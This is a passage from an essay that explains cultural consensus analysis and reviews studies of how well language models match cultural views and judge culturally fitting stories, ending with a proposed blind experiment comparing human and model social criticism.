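Members also disagree with one another, so a researcher who asks them about a model's account needs a way to tell whether they share a view that the account could match. Anthropologists have long had this problem. An ethnographer who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious doesn't know the local answers or which villagers know them best.

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the villagers' answers alone. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of those who know the most. The method works because people who know the culture's answers tend to agree, whereas people who guess agree only by luck.

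In the classic model, each person has a *competence*, c, which is the share of the culture's answers that the person knows. The person guesses the rest. Once luck has been subtracted, the agreement between two people is the product of their competences:

a₁₂ = c₁ × c₂

If two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, they both know the answer to 40 percent of them and always agree on those. On the other 60 percent, at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time, which brings their total agreement to 70 percent. Chance alone would produce 50 percent. Their agreement exceeds that by 20 points out of a possible 50, so their corrected agreement is 0.40.

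The researcher sees only the agreements, but three people are enough to work backward. If a third person has a competence of 0.6, the three corrected agreements are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, and the first person's competence is

c₁ = √(a₁₂ × a₁₃ / a₂₃) = √(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30) = 0.8

With more people, a program looks for the set of competences that best reproduces all the agreements. It then estimates the culture's answers by giving more weight to more competent people. If the person with a competence of 0.8 says yes and the other two say no, the probability that the answer is no is only 57 percent. If the other two had competences of 0.4, the answer would be yes with a probability of 62 percent.

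*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, a study of 135 birth attendants and other women, lists the assumptions all this depends on. Each question must have one culturally correct answer, people must answer independently, and each person must be equally competent on all the questions. Researchers check for a single shared view by measuring how much of the pattern of agreement one underlying view explains. By convention, it should explain at least three times as much as the next one. A person with a negative competence score may belong to a group that has a different view.

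The method also works for contested values. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied it to the answers of 392 people and treated a ratio below three as a sign that there might be no clear shared norm. The method needs more people when they agree less. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results from as few as four people on familiar subjects. *Physician professionalism* calculated a minimum of 28 people per group for an average competence of 0.5, which means an agreement of 0.25.

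Competence in this sense is different from insight. If a researcher had asked Israelites whether God wanted their sacrifices, Amos would have disagreed with nearly everyone and received a low score. But if the researcher had asked what most Israelites would say, he could have scored very well, because he knew the view he was arguing against. Researchers can therefore use consensus theory to test whether a would-be critic knows the common view, as a connected critic must, but not to judge whether one reading of that view is better than another.

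### Ten models among the members

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used consensus theory to treat language models as if they were members of a culture. They took answers from people in ten countries to 146 World Values Survey questions in 12 subject areas. Five countries were ethnically fairly uniform (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five were mixed (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They then asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six wordings of each prompt. All the models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, are now old.

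Pothugunta and Lalor first analyzed people and models together and estimated each respondent's competence, a score for how closely their answers follow the group's. People had the highest average in both kinds of country on at least five subjects: well-being, political participation, migration, social trust, and social norms. On several others, some models scored higher than people. A large Qwen model did well on economic and ethical values, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, came closest to the group's answers on religion and corruption.

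Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score does not mean better cultural knowledge, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose 70 percent of a country says yes to every question, with a different 70 percent each time. A typical citizen gives the majority's answer 70 percent of the time. A program that always says yes gives it every time, so it scores higher than a typical citizen.

They next analyzed people and models separately and compared the results. They measured the share of questions on which the two groups reached the same consensus answer, and how united each group was, meaning how much of its pattern of agreement a single view explained. In the table, a positive difference means the models were more united than the people.

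| Subject | Same answer, mixed countries (%) | Same answer, uniform countries (%) | Difference in unity, mixed | Difference in unity, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100 | 80 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 80 | 88 | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Social values and norms | 61 | 63 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34 | 50 | −0.101 | −0.216 |
| Science and technology | 36 | 48 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
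| Well-being | 44 | 36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on ten of the twelve subjects in the mixed countries and on eight in the uniform ones. On religion, they usually gave the common answer but exaggerated how common it was. On science, they agreed on answers that most people did not give. On ethical values, the subject closest to a social critic's work, they missed the common answer at least half the time and agreed with one another less than people did.

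The models agree with one another more than people do partly because of the study's design. The survey asked people for their own views, while the models had to predict the view of "someone from" a country. Ten anthropologists predicting a typical Peruvian's answers would also agree with one another more than ten Peruvians do. The models learned from overlapping text and each answered six times, so their answers aren't independent. The share of matching answers is also hard to compare across subjects. The corruption questions offered four options and the science questions ten, which makes an exact match on science less likely. The well-being questions asked whether a family had gone without food, medicine or cash in the past year, which depends more on people's circumstances than on their values.

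These doubts don't undermine the finding that matters most for criticism, which is that models can overstate how far a people agree. A model that does this will treat dissenters as mistaken about their own culture. A Malaysian who doubts the common religious view would read that Malaysians think otherwise, even though that doubt may be an old and respectable position in Malaysia. Khan and colleagues found that survey scores also change with the format of the question, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

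### Stories judged by five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) showed community members what models had written, whereas a survey only compares members' answers with a model's. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and several smaller open ones, wrote short illustrated stories about people managing diabetes in everyday life. The stories were set in five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Luo and Kikuyu of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa, and Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. Nineteen representatives, who had lived in the relevant region and spoke its language, each judged about 40 stories about their own community. They marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced their judgment and scored each story from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted their culture.

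Five newer models then scored the same 199 stories by the same rules. The agreement figures below would be 1 if the representatives had given identical scores. The last column gives the range of correlations between the models' scores and the representatives' average.

| Community | Representatives | Agreement among them | Correlation with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
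| Luo | 6 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

The low agreement among the Xichangana representatives reflects differences only about which stories were worse. They gave the stories an average of only 24.5, with little variation, so they agreed that nearly all of them were poor. The model judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher. A developer who relied on those judges would have concluded that the stories were acceptable to the representatives, who found them foreign. Two of the judges also scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low, so leniency alone does not explain their errors.

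For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically reliable. An average of only two representatives' opinions is a noisy standard, but the two agreed well enough that a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of nearly 0.9, so the noise explains only part of the failure. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the Luo results, where the same judges did very well. Ochieng and colleagues conclude that developers should check a model judge against members of each community before relying on it there.

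The representatives' reasons are more useful than the scores. An AmaXhosa participant noticed that *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, had been described as a food, and said that no human storyteller would make that mistake. A Xichangana participant objected to a picture of a man wearing a hat at a medical appointment, which people in that community consider disrespectful. Others noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Such errors are easy to correct once someone points them out.

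Representatives judged that 86 percent of the text passages they marked fit their culture. But some stories had few such passages, or scattered them through a plot that could have happened anywhere, and this weakness was harder to correct. One AmaXhosa participant called a story something "anybody from any culture could narrate". Unlike Forer's students, these readers were protected against vagueness, because the researchers had asked them to point to the particular words that made a story theirs.

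Ochieng and colleagues also brought the representatives together to discuss the stories they had disagreed on, and let them keep or revise their interpretations. This is close to what Walzer means by re-reading. But the stories were about daily life with diabetes and praised healthy habits without accusing anyone. Members who notice that a man should have taken off his hat are judging whether a model has described their manners correctly. They might judge its account quite differently if it described them as failing their own ideals.

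### The complaint about trivia

Most tests of models' cultural knowledge require much less than a story. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, criticize a "trivia-centered paradigm" in which researchers reduce a culture to isolated facts and test models on them with multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Such a test might include a question about a national dish or a holiday greeting. Only one answer counts as correct, so a model loses marks for giving another that half the community would defend.

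Oh and colleagues argue that culture affects tasks that nobody labels as cultural. Koreans often begin an email to a superior at work with a remark about the season or the weather, but tests of email writing seldom check for this. Oh and colleagues also cite a finding that 28 percent of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. They think members of a community should help decide what researchers test, because outsiders don't know what their tests leave out.

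Oh and colleagues also object to treating any society as having one opinion. ChatGPT tended to discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, which is a recognizably American approach, but many Americans put public safety first. The researchers would prefer to test whether a model can explain the range of views within a society. This ability is more important for a social critic, who has to know what the other side will say.

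The complaint about trivia is fair, but a critic needs some of these facts. The rule that a lender must return a cloak by sundown would make a good quiz question, and Amos's accusation depends on it. A model that did not know the rule could not have made the accusation. However, a quiz does not test whether a model can use the rule to notice that the clothes beside the altar belong to somebody who is cold. A high score on a test of facts shows only that a model has some of the knowledge a critic needs. A low score is evidence against any claim that it could criticize the culture from within.

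None of these studies asked members to rate a model's criticism of their own society. Hornsey and Imani's experiments on criticism of Australia come closest, but they did not involve models.

### A blind comparison of critics

An experiment could fill this gap by asking members to compare criticism from several kinds of author without knowing who wrote what. Imagine a country where people say that all children owe their parents equal care, but daughters do nearly all the nursing. Each author would receive the same request, to say in 300 words what, if anything, is wrong with this arrangement. The authors would be:

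- members of the society who have argued about the question before
- foreigners who have lived there for years
- foreigners who have only read about it, though widely
- a model that receives nothing but the request
- the same model with a selection of the country's laws, proverbs and published disputes.

The well-read foreigners are the closest human counterpart to a model. If they did as well as the foreign residents, living in the country would seem to add little to what people can learn by reading.

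The researchers would add two texts as checks, one flattering the country for the devotion of its families and one saying only that people should share burdens fairly, which applies to any society. If members rated these as highly as the best criticism, the experiment would be measuring how pleasing or vague a text is, and its other results would mean little.

Authors would have to leave out claims to membership such as "we" and "our mothers", because models can adopt an insider's manner without an insider's knowledge. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) examined three models' answers to 376,000 questions from online forums about seven countries, and found that the models differed in how often they took an insider's stance. The measure deliberately ignored accuracy, since a speaker can sound local and be wrong. But removing all of a text's style may also weaken its criticism,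 since Amos's verse was part of what reached his listeners. The researchers could run the comparison with both edited and unedited texts to see how much members' judgments depend on manner.

The judges should be people who disagree, including daughters who nurse their parents, brothers who don't, elderly parents, and people who moved away. Before reading anything, they would answer questions about what children owe their parents. Consensus analysis would then show whether they share one view or divide into groups, so the researchers would not have to guess at the divisions. To be safe, the researchers could assume an average competence of only 0.5, as the study of physicians did, and recruit about 30 people for each group.

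For each pair of texts, the judges would say which one better expresses something people in their country care about, and which would be harder for a defender of the present arrangement to answer. They would say separately whether they agreed with each text's conclusion, because people readily recognize their values in an argument that favors their own side. Choosing between two texts is safer than scoring them because the same score can mean different things in different countries. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores.

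The most informative judgments would come from people who reject a text's conclusion. Suppose 90 percent of the daughters but only 20 percent of the brothers recognized a real value of their country in one text, while 75 percent of the daughters and 65 percent of the brothers recognized one in another. Although the first text would be more popular among the daughters it defends, the second would be the better example of connected criticism, because most of the brothers admitted that it held them to a standard of their own.

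After the blind round, the researchers would reveal who wrote each criticism and ask the judges to choose again. If a model's criticism did well blind but badly afterward, the model would have the knowledge it needed and lack only the standing to criticize. If the criticism did badly from the start, the judges' comments might show whether the model had misread the ideal or merely written like a machine. The judges would choose once more some weeks later, after the camps had argued about the texts, in case they had changed their minds. Flattery might appeal to them less by then, and a criticism that had first annoyed them might seem fair.

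Judges may identify a model by its style, as the AmaXhosa participant did, so they should also guess each text's author, and the researchers should check whether those guesses explain the ratings. A model may repeat criticism that a member has already published, which is a reason to choose a recent or local dispute. In a country that punishes dissent, people may be afraid to agree with criticism of the government, even in private. A community's least powerful members are the easiest to leave out of such a panel, but they often know best where its ideals fail.
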